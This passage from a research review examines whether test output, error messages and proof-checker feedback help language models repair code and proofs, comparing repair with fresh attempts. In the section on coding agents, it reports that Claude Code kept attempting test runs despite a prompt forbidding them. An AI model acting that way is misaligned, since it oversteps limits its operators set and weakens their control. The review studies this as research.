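Verma's explanation is anchoring. To measure it, Verma calculated the textual similarity between consecutive attempts, where 1 means identical. Average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the prompt included the failed program than with fresh attempts. The share of retries nearly identical to the previous attempt (similarity above 0.95) rose from 2–14% to 33–68%. A near-copy can still be a good repair, since changing one character sometimes fixes a bug, but many of these retries must have changed nothing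 that mattered.

Reflection lowered similarity by 0.04 to 0.12 compared with plain feedback. It also gave the best results of the three conditions that showed the failed program, except for the exact tie at 1.5B. That fits the anchoring account, although writing out a diagnosis might help for other reasons.

Small models might instead do worse because the longer prompt distracts them. To test this, Verma put two solved examples from other tasks in the prompt and found no significant change, with any effect limited to about 3.5 points either way. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the examples affected one attempt at each task, whereas the anchoring penalty built up over as many as eight retries. The sizes of the two effects therefore aren't directly comparable.

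More direct evidence comes from Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, who measured how likely a model was to write the failed text again. Let $\pi(a \mid C)$ be the probability that a model writes action $a$ in context $C$. After $a$ fails, the new context $C'$ also contains $a$ and its error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C')$$

Recording a failed action made all six models tested more likely to repeat it, both on simulated tool calls and on repairing MBPP programs. The models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On average, the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed action by about 2.8.

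Gumaan then split the change into two parts:

$$-G = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{message}}$$

The first part of the effect is the change when the context contains the failed action followed by a neutral acknowledgement. The second is the further change when the real error message replaces the acknowledgement. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error message made repetition slightly less likely, but not by nearly enough to offset the copying.

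Adding an instruction not to repeat the action didn't help. Replacing the failed action with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure produced the most repetition when the model ran without randomness, because an identical prompt then leads to an identical answer.

These measurements concern repetition. Gumaan created the failures by altering correct actions in a fixed way, so every model faced the same mistakes. The measurements support anchoring as a mechanism but do not show how many more programs a model would solve without anchoring.

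Verma also checked whether the penalty was specific to the Qwen models or to the compressed weights used in the main experiment. With uncompressed weights, the 1.5B model still scored 6.3 points lower with feedback than with fresh attempts. DeepSeek-Coder, from a different developer, showed the same pattern. The placebo condition scored 13.8 points below fresh attempts for its 1.3B model and 4.5 points below for its 6.7B model.

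Across the six configurations, a model's score on its first programs correlated at 0.96 with the difference between the placebo and fresh attempts. Verma concludes that anchoring lowers scores less as first attempts improve, because staying close to a good attempt does less harm. But the penalty is measured as a share of all tasks, and weaker models have more failed tasks on which to lose points. As a share of the tasks each model initially failed, the penalty is about 17% for both DeepSeek 1.3B, which got 20% of its first programs right, and Qwen 3B, which got 60% right. It is 11% for DeepSeek 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. Calculated this way, the correlation is about 0.6, and the trend depends mostly on the two strongest models.

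### Tasks that eight samples had failed

İşcan tested harder cases, using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and problems from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a similarly extended version of HumanEval. İşcan kept 290 pairings of a task with a model in which eight earlier samples had all failed the visible tests. Each condition got four new attempts at each pairing, and a solution counted only if it also passed hidden tests.

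The prompts that included code used the failed program that passed the most visible tests. The "test facts" were up to six of the visible tests that it failed, with their inputs and expected outputs. In the placebo condition, İşcan kept the same program and instruction but replaced the facts with an equal number of generic statements about requirements.

| Condition | Failed program in prompt | Test facts in prompt | Solved, out of 290 |
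| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh attempts | no | no | 26 |
| Program and test facts | yes | yes | 26 |
| Test facts alone | no | yes | 15 |
| Program and generic statements | yes | no | 11 |
| Program alone | yes | no | 8 |

Fresh attempts produced 18 more solutions than showing the model its failed program alone, in line with Verma's result. Adding test facts to the program eliminated this difference. With the facts, the model solved 21 pairings that it did not solve with the program alone, while the reverse happened on 3. Compared with the placebo, the corresponding counts were 22 and 7. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the content of the feedback mattered in this sample.

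However, it didn't solve more pairings in total than fresh attempts did. Each condition solved 20 pairings that the other missed, and only 6 were solved by both. Together they solved 46, but that took eight attempts per pairing instead of four, and İşcan didn't test whether eight fresh attempts would have done as well. The tasks were ones that earlier samples had failed, which should, if anything, have put fresh attempts at a disadvantage, so the tie is a better result for fresh attempts than it appears.

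The prompts with code also contained a sentence saying that the solution had failed and asking for a corrected, different one. İşcan also tested adding this sentence to the original prompt without any code. This produced solutions for 23 pairings, compared with 26 for fresh attempts and 8 for the bare program. The sentence therefore doesn't explain most of the harm, which must come from the code itself or the length it adds to the prompt. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

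The model solved 15 when shown the test facts without the program, fewer than with fresh attempts. This is surprising because extra examples of correct behaviour should clarify the task. The difference could still be chance, since 23 pairings were solved only by fresh attempts and 12 only with the facts.

### Why the two studies differ on the content of feedback

Neither study found that test output made repair significantly better than fresh attempts, but their results differ on whether test output helps once the failed program is in the prompt. İşcan's bare-program condition is the nearest equivalent to Verma's placebo, because both contain the failed program and a notice of failure. Adding test facts to the bare-program condition solved a further 6.2% of İşcan's pairings, while Verma found no detectable benefit over the placebo.

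The choice of tasks accounts for part of this. Verma retried every task that a single program had failed, and eight fresh attempts at 1.5B solved 42% of them. İşcan had already removed the tasks that eight samples could solve, and four fresh attempts solved only 9% of the rest. The effect of the message is easier to see when fewer tasks are solved by luck in every condition.

Verma's percentages also include tasks that a model solved on its first attempt, which makes any effect on the failed tasks look smaller. The 3B model failed 152 tasks at first. If test output had helped it solve an extra 6.2% of them, as in İşcan's experiment, its score would have risen by about 2.5 points. Verma measured a rise of 2.6 points and reported it as not significant. An experiment of this size can easily fail to detect an effect as large as İşcan's.

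Feedback beat the placebo by 0.8 to 2.6 points in five of Verma's six configurations and tied in the sixth. As a share of initially failed tasks, the advantage ranges from zero to 6.5% and is mostly around 3% to 4%. The configurations share the same tasks, and two of them use the same model, so the six results aren't independent. Still, a small benefit fits Verma's data at least as well as no benefit.

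Scoring doesn't explain the disagreement. Verma showed the model failing inputs from the same tests that determined the score, which should have made feedback look better. İşcan's stricter rule didn't create the effect either. The difference was larger on the visible tests alone than after hidden testing, with the program with facts passing on 35 pairings and the bare program on 13.

İşcan's estimate may also be too high, because the main run used new samples on the same 290 pairings that had suggested the hypothesis in an earlier run. On 60 other pairings, the placebo led to two more solutions than the real facts. İşcan later tried 69 pairings in which the best failed program passed at least a third of the visible tests, since repair had looked most promising there. The real facts led to one more solution than the placebo. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even for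 the main run, İşcan had calculated that two of the planned comparisons would have less than a 40% chance of reaching significance if the true effects were half as large as first observed.

Together, the results suggest that test output helps small models somewhat in repairing a failed program, roughly enough to offset the harm of showing them that program. The size of this benefit is still uncertain.

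### Larger models and reasoning models

The penalty had almost disappeared by 7B, and people mostly use much larger models for programming. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to four rounds of repair. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a 257-problem version of MBPP. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

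Those figures compare repair with a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because Arimbur's software sometimes couldn't extract its first program correctly from the reasoning text around it. A second attempt can fix this failure without correcting any mistake in the code.

For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with fresh attempts on HumanEval. Repair did as well or better for all except Llama 3.1 8B, and it used fewer tokens. The 8B model had gained 9.8 points from repair, so this is another case in which repair clearly improved on a single attempt but did worse than fresh attempts. The results for the larger models are encouraging for repair, but Arimbur ran repairs with randomness switched off and fresh attempts with a fairly high level of it, so the conditions differed in more than the feedback.

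Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to make better use of repeated feedback. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, tested four models on the 32 problems they had failed most often in a set from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. Each model got up to ten attempts, and the prompt included all its previous programs and their test results. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept solving more problems over the ten rounds. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't reason in this way, often stopped improving after one or two rounds.

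Their step-by-step results show a similar difference. When a Python program gave a wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's next version passed more test cases 60.0% of the time, compared with 28.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Programs that ran too slowly were harder to improve for most of the models, since they often needed a different algorithm. (Passing more test cases counts as a "fix" in these figures, even if the program is still wrong.)

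Zhang and Kothari conclude that reasoning helps a model interpret feedback. That is plausible, but they did not include a condition with ten fresh attempts. A reasoning model might also produce more varied programs when it tries again, which would keep raising its score even without feedback. Scores may also have risen because the problems were selected for the models' earlier failures, and models tend to do better on a second try at such problems.

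### What the message contains

Some experiments fix the number of attempts and vary only the feedback message. They can show whether one kind of feedback works better than another, even when they don't show whether any of it works better than a fresh attempt.

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of an earlier benchmark, FeedbackEval. It gave two models one chance to repair a faulty Python program for each of 394 tasks. Many of the faults had been introduced deliberately, so a model was often repairing code it hadn't written.

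| Feedback (% repaired) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test output | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| A generic request to fix the code | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Output of a static code checker | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Comments imitating a human reviewer, written by GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 56.0 |

The generic request is a placebo, and real test output beat it by 2.9 and 4.1 points. The other two kinds of feedback did worse than the placebo, so adding information about a program can be worse than adding none. The comments came from a smaller model than the models making the repairs, the reverse of the arrangement that helped in Olausson and colleagues' experiment. If many of the comments were wrong, they could easily have misled the stronger models.

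The ranking did not carry over to Java. On 50 Java programs with logical errors, GPT-4o-mini repaired 86% with the generic request and 82% with test output, a difference that could be due to chance. Lalonde and colleagues suggest that the Java test messages contained less useful detail. The bugs may also have been too easy to show a difference, because GPT-4o-mini had created them itself. The study did not test fresh attempts in either language.

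The way a message describes a failure can also affect whether the model repairs the program. A pilot study in *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described the same failure in two ways. One message gave the input with the expected and actual outputs. The other stated a general rule that the program had broken, for example that a sorting function must return its results in order. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the success rate was 28.1% before repair, 32.0% after the first kind of message and 36.2% after the second.

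They also compared showing the model the shortest failing input with showing it the longest. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, the shortest raised the average success rate by 13.2 points and the longest by 9.1. On HumanEval, the difference was about one point. Since every repair got one attempt, these gaps come from the choice of message. The gains over the unrepaired programs are harder to interpret because the pilot had no blind second attempt for comparison.

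By far the largest effect of feedback content comes from Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 30 tasks that involved writing regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others, from English descriptions. They checked each pattern against 24 strings. The model solved 17% of tasks on the first try. Within four turns, it solved 27% with general requests to correct itself, 23% when told only how many strings it had got wrong, and 90% when the message included up to two strings that the pattern wrongly accepted and up to two that it wrongly rejected.

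The experiment had no fresh-attempt condition, but extra turns can't explain the difference, because the conditions with vaguer feedback allowed just as many. The examples probably helped so much because the descriptions were ambiguous. For a task described as "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral", further counterexamples led the model to replace a pattern that accepted any text containing "dog" with one that accepted only the word by itself or a single letter, digit or underscore. The description alone gives little reason to make that change. The failing strings supplied information that the description lacked, whereas MBPP and HumanEval problems usually state most of what a program should do.

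The 90% also overstates how many patterns were right. The strings in the feedback messages came from the same 24 used for scoring, and three rounds could reveal half of them. In a longer run, the model eventually handled all 24 strings correctly on every task. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for other strings on which the model's patterns and the intended ones disagreed, and gave the model up to two more chances to repair its patterns. Seven of the 30 patterns still failed the final search.

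## Models trained on test results and proof-checker messages

The small models in Verma's experiments often returned a failed program almost unchanged. Training may correct this. In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning from execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to do so with two Llama 3.1 models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The training used about 12,700 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model writes a program, and software runs it on the problem's visible tests. If any test fails, the failing input is added to the conversation along with the expected and actual outputs or the error message, and the model tries again, up to three programs in total. The last program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests, including a hidden set, and −1 if it fails any. Smaller penalties apply to replies without valid code and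 to drifting too far from the original model. Because the hidden tests never appear in the conversation, the model can't earn the reward by copying expected outputs into its program.

The table compares two ways of using a budget of three programs on 165 new problems.

| Model (% solved) | Three independent programs | Up to three programs, with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, original | 11.8 | 10.5 |
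| Llama 8B, after RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 70B, original | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 70B, after RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, no RLEF | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, feedback raised scores about as much as fresh attempts did. After training, it raised them 6.3 points more for the 8B model and 9.8 points more for the 70B model.

The 70B model had also become better at competitive programming in general. When Gehring and colleagues trained it to write single programs without feedback, it still reached 32.9% when given feedback at test time. So a little under half of its improvement from 27.4% to 40.1% didn't require practice with feedback. The same training left the 8B model at 10.9%, so nearly all of the smaller model's improvement required that practice.

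Some of the skill at using feedback carried over to easier problems. On MBPP+, training raised the advantage of feedback over independent programs from 2.2 to 6.1 points for the 8B model and from 3.3 to 4.6 for the 70B model. On HumanEval+, the advantage rose from −1.4 to 2.0 points for the 8B model but stayed at 1.8 for the 70B model, whose higher score came entirely from writing better programs in general.

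### Test output from an unrelated problem

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models had simply learned to vary their programs more between attempts. They replaced the real test output with output from a faulty program for a different problem. The conversation still ended as soon as a program passed the real visible tests, and the limit on attempts stayed the same.

When given the wrong output, the models repaired far fewer programs. The success rate of a single conversation fell, and the drop was larger when the models had more attempts. However, the chance of at least one success in ten conversations fell only slightly. The trained models evidently use the content of the message to correct a program, but they also produce varied programs when the message is useless, and some of those are right. Before training, the models often repeated the same program despite the reported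 errors. After training, they made larger edits, so RLEF seems to have made them less likely to stick to an earlier program, as well as teaching them to use the message.

The size of the drop is a little hard to interpret because test output from another problem is misleading as well as uninformative. A model that has learned to rely on test output may damage a nearly correct program by changing it to fit a test that doesn't apply. The drop could therefore be larger than the benefit Verma's placebo measured, which was the benefit of real output over a neutral notice of failure.

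In another experiment, Gehring and colleagues trained the 8B model with only a request to try again in place of test output. It solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% after RLEF. But this version also always wrote three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the visible tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing the test output and how much from removing the stopping rule.

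### Imitating successful repairs

A simpler way to teach the skill would be to train a model to imitate successful repairs. Gehring and colleagues generated 313,639 successful conversations with the 70B model and trained both models on the final programs. The 8B model then solved 10.0% of the test problems and the 70B model 27.2%, no better than before. Kumar and colleagues reported a similar failure when they used imitation to teach self-correction without a verdict.

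In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues compared two ways of making a model benefit from longer reasoning: training it to imitate successful reasoning traces, and using a verifier's scores to guide reinforcement learning or search. They proved that, under certain conditions, the verifier-based approach does better with the same compute and data, and that the gap grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens the model may generate, provided the training data grows too. Quadrupling the token budget would then about double the gap.

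The theorem has two main conditions:

- The original model's correct solutions to a problem must vary, for example in length or style. An imitator has to learn to reproduce all this variety, even though any one correct solution would do.
- The rewards for the model's sampled solutions must be spread out, so that some samples do clearly better than its average. Otherwise the verifier has little to select from.

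Setlur and colleagues say that real models generally vary enough, and their experiments on mathematics problems, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, fit the prediction. But "verifier" here means something that scores an answer as right or wrong, so the theorem supports using test results as a reward but doesn't address whether a model benefits from reading an error message.

### What a proof checker returns

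If error messages help anywhere, they should help in formal proofs. A Lean proof is largely a series of commands, called tactics, that change the goal (the statement still to be proved). When a tactic fails, Lean returns the line, an error message and often the current goal and the facts available for proving it. By contrast, a failed unit test shows that the program's output was wrong for one input, but the fault could be anywhere in the program. Lean also verifies the whole proof before accepting it.

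The line where Lean reports an error isn't always the line with the mistake. If a proof uses a theorem that almost fits, Lean may accept that line and report an error much further down.

Lean's messages are also repetitive. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, found that three kinds of message made up 52% of the errors from one 8B prover on MiniF2F, a set of school-level and olympiad problems. The three were an unknown name, a goal left unproved, and the failure of `linarith`, a tool that proves simple inequalities automatically. Li and colleagues argue that this should make repair easier to learn, because a fix learned on one problem may work on others with the same message.

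### Training on broken proofs

Public collections of Lean proofs contain almost no failed proofs for models to learn from. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created failed proofs by breaking 39,492 correct ones in various ways. The resulting dataset, APRIL, has 260,125 failed proofs, each with Lean's error message, the goal at the point of failure, a correct proof and a language model's explanation of the error.

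After training on APRIL, a 4B Qwen model repaired 27.4% of new failed proofs in one attempt, up from 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised prover eight times its size, repaired 26.8%. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model only to repair proofs, and not to explain the errors as well, it repaired 31.2%.

These gains are large, but they depend heavily on how the proof was broken. The results for the 8B version of Goedel-Prover show this best, because it could already write Lean:

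| How the proof was broken | Repaired before training (%) | Repaired after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics swapped for similar ones | 19.6 | 41.7 |
| A theorem swapped for a related one | 12.7 | 36.8 |
| One line rewritten by a language model | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| The rest of the proof rewritten by a language model | 19.4 | 20.8 |

Nearly all the improvement was on mechanical swaps. Training made almost no difference on the lines written by a language model, which are presumably closer to the mistakes a prover makes in practice. Wang and colleagues also didn't test repair without the error message, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading that message. The Qwen model may have improved a good deal just from learning Lean.

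Li and colleagues trained on errors that provers had made themselves, and their comparisons are more informative about the effect of the messages. A 7B prover solved 277 of 477 MiniF2F problems when given two independent attempts at each. The researchers then trained it to use its second attempt to repair its first proof, guided by Lean's messages. When each message was inserted in the proof at the line where the error occurred, the prover solved 279 problems after one pass through the training data and 284 after two. When all the messages were appended at the end, it solved 272 after one pass and 246 after two.

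The best result is only seven problems better than resampling, which could easily be chance. The 38-problem gap between the two formats is much harder to dismiss. Both contain the same messages, so the location of an error seems to be useful mainly when the model doesn't have to match it to the code itself. (The totals include problems solved on the first attempt, so part of the gap could come from training that made first attempts worse.)

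The gains were much larger on harder problems with more attempts. PutnamBench has 660 problems from a university mathematics competition. Before Li and colleagues trained it, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 32 of them with 64 fresh attempts per problem, and 46 when some of the 64 attempts could repair earlier failures. Its developers had already given it some ability to correct proofs. Training it to imitate a fixed set of repairs raised the score only to 47. *Expert iteration*, in which the model attempts new problems and then trains on its own successful repairs, raised it to 63. With extra training on complete proofs alone, the model solved 28, so additional practice with Lean doesn't explain the result.

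Li and colleagues also work out when repair should beat fresh attempts. Their search chooses at random between starting again and repairing one of the earlier failures. Over 64 attempts, it starts from scratch about 4.7 times on average. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a repair with probability $r$, the chance of solving the problem is roughly

$$1-(1-p)^{4.7}(1-r)^{59.3}$$

compared with $1-(1-p)^{64}$ for fresh attempts alone. The search does better exactly when $r$ is greater than $p$. If $p$ is 0.001 and $r$ is 0.003, it solves the problem about 17% of the time, compared with 6%. Repair can therefore be very unreliable and still be worthwhile, as long as fresh attempts are worse. The calculation treats all failed proofs as equally repairable, which they aren't.

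The success rate varied widely with the type of error. On the hardest MiniF2F problems, the trained Goedel model fixed 4.0% of errors in which Lean failed to infer a required piece of background structure, and 1.4% of unknown-name errors. It fixed only 0.07% of `linarith` failures, although these made up a quarter of the errors in its original training data. A wrong name often has a local fix, whereas a failed inequality proof may mean that the whole approach is wrong.

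The trained Goedel model solved more PutnamBench problems than the original while using almost the same number of tokens. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 41 problems using 979 million tokens, and the trained model solved 104 using 986 million. Repair prompts were about ten times as long, but the answers were much shorter, so the trained model generated only about half as many tokens. The prompts stayed manageable partly because they contained only the latest failed proof and the proof checker's messages about it.

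Training on verifier messages can also teach skills that have little to do with reading them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 30B Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier checks them against a formal specification. Tan first removed many tasks whose specifications were so weak that trivial programs could pass. The model had up to four attempts at each task and earned less reward the longer it took. On each retry, the prompt included its last program and the verifier's messages. The share of new tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

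Much of what the model learned was basic. Replies in the wrong format fell from about 70% of attempts to 1–2%, and the share of programs that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share of individual attempts that passed verification rose only to about 10%. Tan didn't train a comparison model without the messages, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.

### Which checker messages help

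Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, varied the messages directly, using two openly available models with no extra training. The task was to prove in ACL2s, another theorem prover, that a function eventually stops. To do this, the model has to find a *measure*, a quantity that gets smaller every time the function calls itself and can't keep shrinking forever. For example, one function replaces $a$ and $b$ with $3a$ and $2b$ as long as $0 < a < b$. Each call shrinks the ratio $b/a$ by a third, so the model can use $3b/a$, rounded down, as the measure.

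They tested four levels of feedback, each of which contained everything in the previous one:

1. No feedback, so that the model simply tried again.
2. The last measure the model had proposed.
3. The last measure plus any errors that stopped ACL2s from accepting it as a valid definition, such as unbalanced parentheses.
4. All of this plus the reason the proof failed, with an input for which the measure didn't work if the software could find one.

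The fourth level worked best for both models, whether Medley and Manolios counted queries or measured the time taken. Adding a history of earlier attempts made the results worse, even though it gave the models strictly more information. Giving them the full output that a human user of the prover would see also made the results worse.

For gpt-oss-120b, one of the models, giving no feedback was among the four best settings. Medley and Manolios suggest this may be why several leading provers have done well with little or no use of error messages. The results fit the evidence on anchoring in short programs. Li and colleagues' prompts, which also leave out the history, may have partly avoided this problem.

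### Checking during the search and at the end

A system can use a proof checker just to accept or reject complete proofs. When the checker rejects a proof, the model writes another without seeing why the last one failed. This is resampling with a very reliable stopping rule. Medley and Manolios describe an earlier system for termination proofs that worked this way.

The checker can also guide the search for a proof by supplying error messages or dividing up the problem. In Medley and Manolios's best system, ACL2s split each function into its separate loops, the model found a measure for each loop, and ACL2s combined them into a full proof. This system solved 39% more problems than the model did with feedback alone. A misleading message during the search wastes time, but it can't make a false theorem pass as long as the final check is sound.

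Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *ShannonProver*, used a checker in both roles to produce long proofs that cryptographic schemes are secure. Their system writes proofs in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and submits them one tactic at a time. Given only the specification of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme used in internet security, and the theorem to prove, it completed the proof in about 5 hours for about $420. The original proof is thought to have taken experts several months. About 20% of the intermediate lemmas had to be reworked after attempts to prove them, so the checker affected the argument's structure as well as certifying the result.

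Ma and colleagues also tested giving an agent more than the checker's own messages, using 40 lemmas and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. The baseline agent saw the new goal or the error message after every tactic. The other agent also received a list of existing lemmas that applied at that point, and software filled in technical details that the agent had left out of a command.

EasyCrypt rejected a similar share of the agent's first tries at new tactics with and without the extra help. On lemmas that required inventing an invariant, a property that stays true throughout a computation, it rejected a larger share with the help. Ma and colleagues think this was because the agent was attempting more ambitious invariants. But with the help, the agent spent a much smaller share of its budget on runs of rejected tactics. Without it, the agent would often choose the right lemma, get the syntax wrong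 a few times and abandon the idea for a worse one.

Both agents received the checker's messages, so this is evidence for the benefit of better feedback, not of having feedback at all. Some of the saving came from software correcting the commands, which requires no understanding from the model. The comparison covers only lemmas that both agents proved.

EasyCrypt checks each step of a proof, but it can accept a formally correct tactic that leads to a dead end many steps later. On the two harder types of lemma, a single agent that could undo its own steps succeeded in 67% of runs. Letting the system start further agents from earlier points in the proof raised this to 90%, mostly because a second agent could finish the proof after the first had failed.

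## Coding agents prevented from running tests

A formal proof is of little use until a checker accepts it, but a programmer can sometimes fix a bug correctly just by reading the code. A *coding agent* may be able to do this too. Coding agents are language models that work in a loop with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. To fix a reported bug, an agent usually reads the report and the relevant code, edits the code, runs some tests, and revises the edit if the results suggest a problem. Programmers call the resulting set of edits a *patch*.

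Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found an average of 8.8 test runs per bug report in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. The average ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 depending on the agent and the model. Each run takes time, and its output fills part of the model's limited context window. Someone also has to maintain a working installation of every project, with the right versions of its dependencies.

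An earlier system, Agentless, did well on SWE-bench without repeatedly running tests. But it also replaced the agent's loop with a fixed sequence of steps, so its results don't isolate the effect of execution. Lin and colleagues kept each agent the same and changed only what it was allowed to run.

### Five levels of access

The experiment used the first 100 issues from each of two subsets of SWE-bench, called Lite and Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each issue once in each of five conditions, for 3,000 attempts in total:

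- With no execution, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers didn't install the software that the project depends on. The agent could still run short Python commands.
- With a budget of one run, the prompt allowed one test run and told the agent that unused budget was a wasted opportunity.
- With a budget of three runs, the prompt was otherwise the same.
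- With a cost reminder, the agent could run anything, but the prompt told it that each run had a cost.
- With unlimited execution, the prompt set no restrictions.

| Agent and subset (% solved) | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
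| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents' solve rates were an average of 1.25 points higher with unlimited execution than with no execution. For OpenCode, the average difference was zero. None of the six differences was significant on McNemar's test.

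Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and 48% to 54% less time. Codex used only 1% to 14% fewer tokens and saved little or no time.

The budget conditions are harder to interpret because nothing enforced the budgets. With a budget of one run, Claude Code started more than six test runs per issue and OpenCode between 11 and 13. OpenCode still did best in this condition. Lin and colleagues think unlimited test output was more than its model could handle, since the model produced many more empty patches without a budget. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results on Lite, where OpenCode ran more tests and used more tokens with the budget of one than with no limit.

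Claude Code didn't fully obey the ban on execution either. It attempted about 0.8 test runs per issue and got a usable result from slightly under 0.4, compared with about 5 when execution was unlimited. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the no-execution condition on Verified, using software to block the test commands. Claude Code solved 63% of the issues, versus 67% with unlimited execution, so forbidden test runs can't explain much of its success.

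### Runs helped and runs hurt

Of the 600 agent-issue pairs across the three agents, 547 had the same outcome with and without execution. The agent succeeded only with execution in 29 pairs and only without it in 24.

Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that execution helps and hurts about equally often. However, each agent made only one attempt per condition, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed. Some of these 53 outcomes would presumably have changed if the agents had repeated the same condition, so execution could have helped in considerably fewer cases, and hurt in considerably fewer too.

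The experiment can rule out a large average benefit on these issues, but not a modest one. Of the commercial agents' 400 pairings, execution helped on 21 and hurt on 16. If the pairings are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.7 percentage points to a gain of about 4.2. Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether each difference was smaller than 5 points, and could establish this in only one of the six comparisons.

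Claude Code did slightly better with execution in every version of the Verified comparison, by 3.0 points in the main run, 4.0 when software blocked execution, and 4.8 on the issues where it had fully complied with the ban. These comparisons share the same unlimited-execution runs, so they don't independently confirm one another, but a small benefit is quite plausible.

### Why execution changed so few outcomes

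Lin and colleagues give two reasons, based on the issues an agent either solved in both conditions or failed in both. The first is that the commercial agents could already find the right file. Even on issues it failed both times, Claude Code edited at least one correct file 85.7% of the time with execution and 84.5% without it. Codex did so 90.9% and 89.1% of the time. On issues they solved both times, the agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time, but this is less informative because a successful patch almost has to edit the right file.

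On 55% of the issues that it solved both times, Claude Code ran code to reproduce the bug before editing anything, but only about half of those runs contained information about where the bug was.

The second reason is that agents' own tests often pass on patches that fail the official tests, which gives the agents little reason to keep looking for a mistake. Lin and colleagues looked at the issues that each agent failed both times and on which it had tested its patch. At least one test run had passed on 81% of these issues for Claude Code and on all of them for Codex.

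One passing run is an easy standard to meet, though, because a test unrelated to the bug can also pass. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

OpenCode usually had a different problem, which was that it had little test feedback to work with. It tested its patch on only about half of the issues it failed, and got a passing run on 11% of those. About 19% of its test runs on these issues reported a failed test, and roughly 72% gave no clear pass or fail.

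Many attempts also left little for feedback to change. Depending on the agent and condition, 54% to 66% of the commercial agents' attempts consisted of a single edit with no later revision. (Nor did the benefit of execution grow steadily with the size of the official fix.)

### Memorisation, newer models and other tasks

The official fixes for SWE-bench issues are public, so a model may have memorized some of them in training, which would make tests less useful. To check for this, Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical on 24% of issues for Claude Code, 1% for Codex and 14% for OpenCode. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, but a model could still have memorized roughly what a fix involved and written it differently each time.

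Lin and colleagues also note that OpenCode's model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, and the fixes were on GitHub before either benchmark existed. OpenCode also solved only about 10% of the issues in either condition, which left little room for a difference between them.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) test memorisation more directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using a benchmark they built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They showed models the first 40% of a block of changed code and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19% of the blocks almost word for word. It did no better on the projects it had memorised than on the others, but the confidence interval ran from 18 points worse to 8 points better, so the effect of memorisation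 on success is uncertain.

The models in Lin and colleagues' experiment are also from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show whether later models need tests less because they reason better, or benefit from tests more because they write and interpret them better.

Its conclusion also applies only to bugs like those in SWE-bench, where a report describes the faulty behaviour and a careful reader can often work out the cause from the code. Lin and colleagues mention that execution may matter more for making a program faster, which can require measuring where it spends its time, and for finding security flaws that appear only while the program runs.

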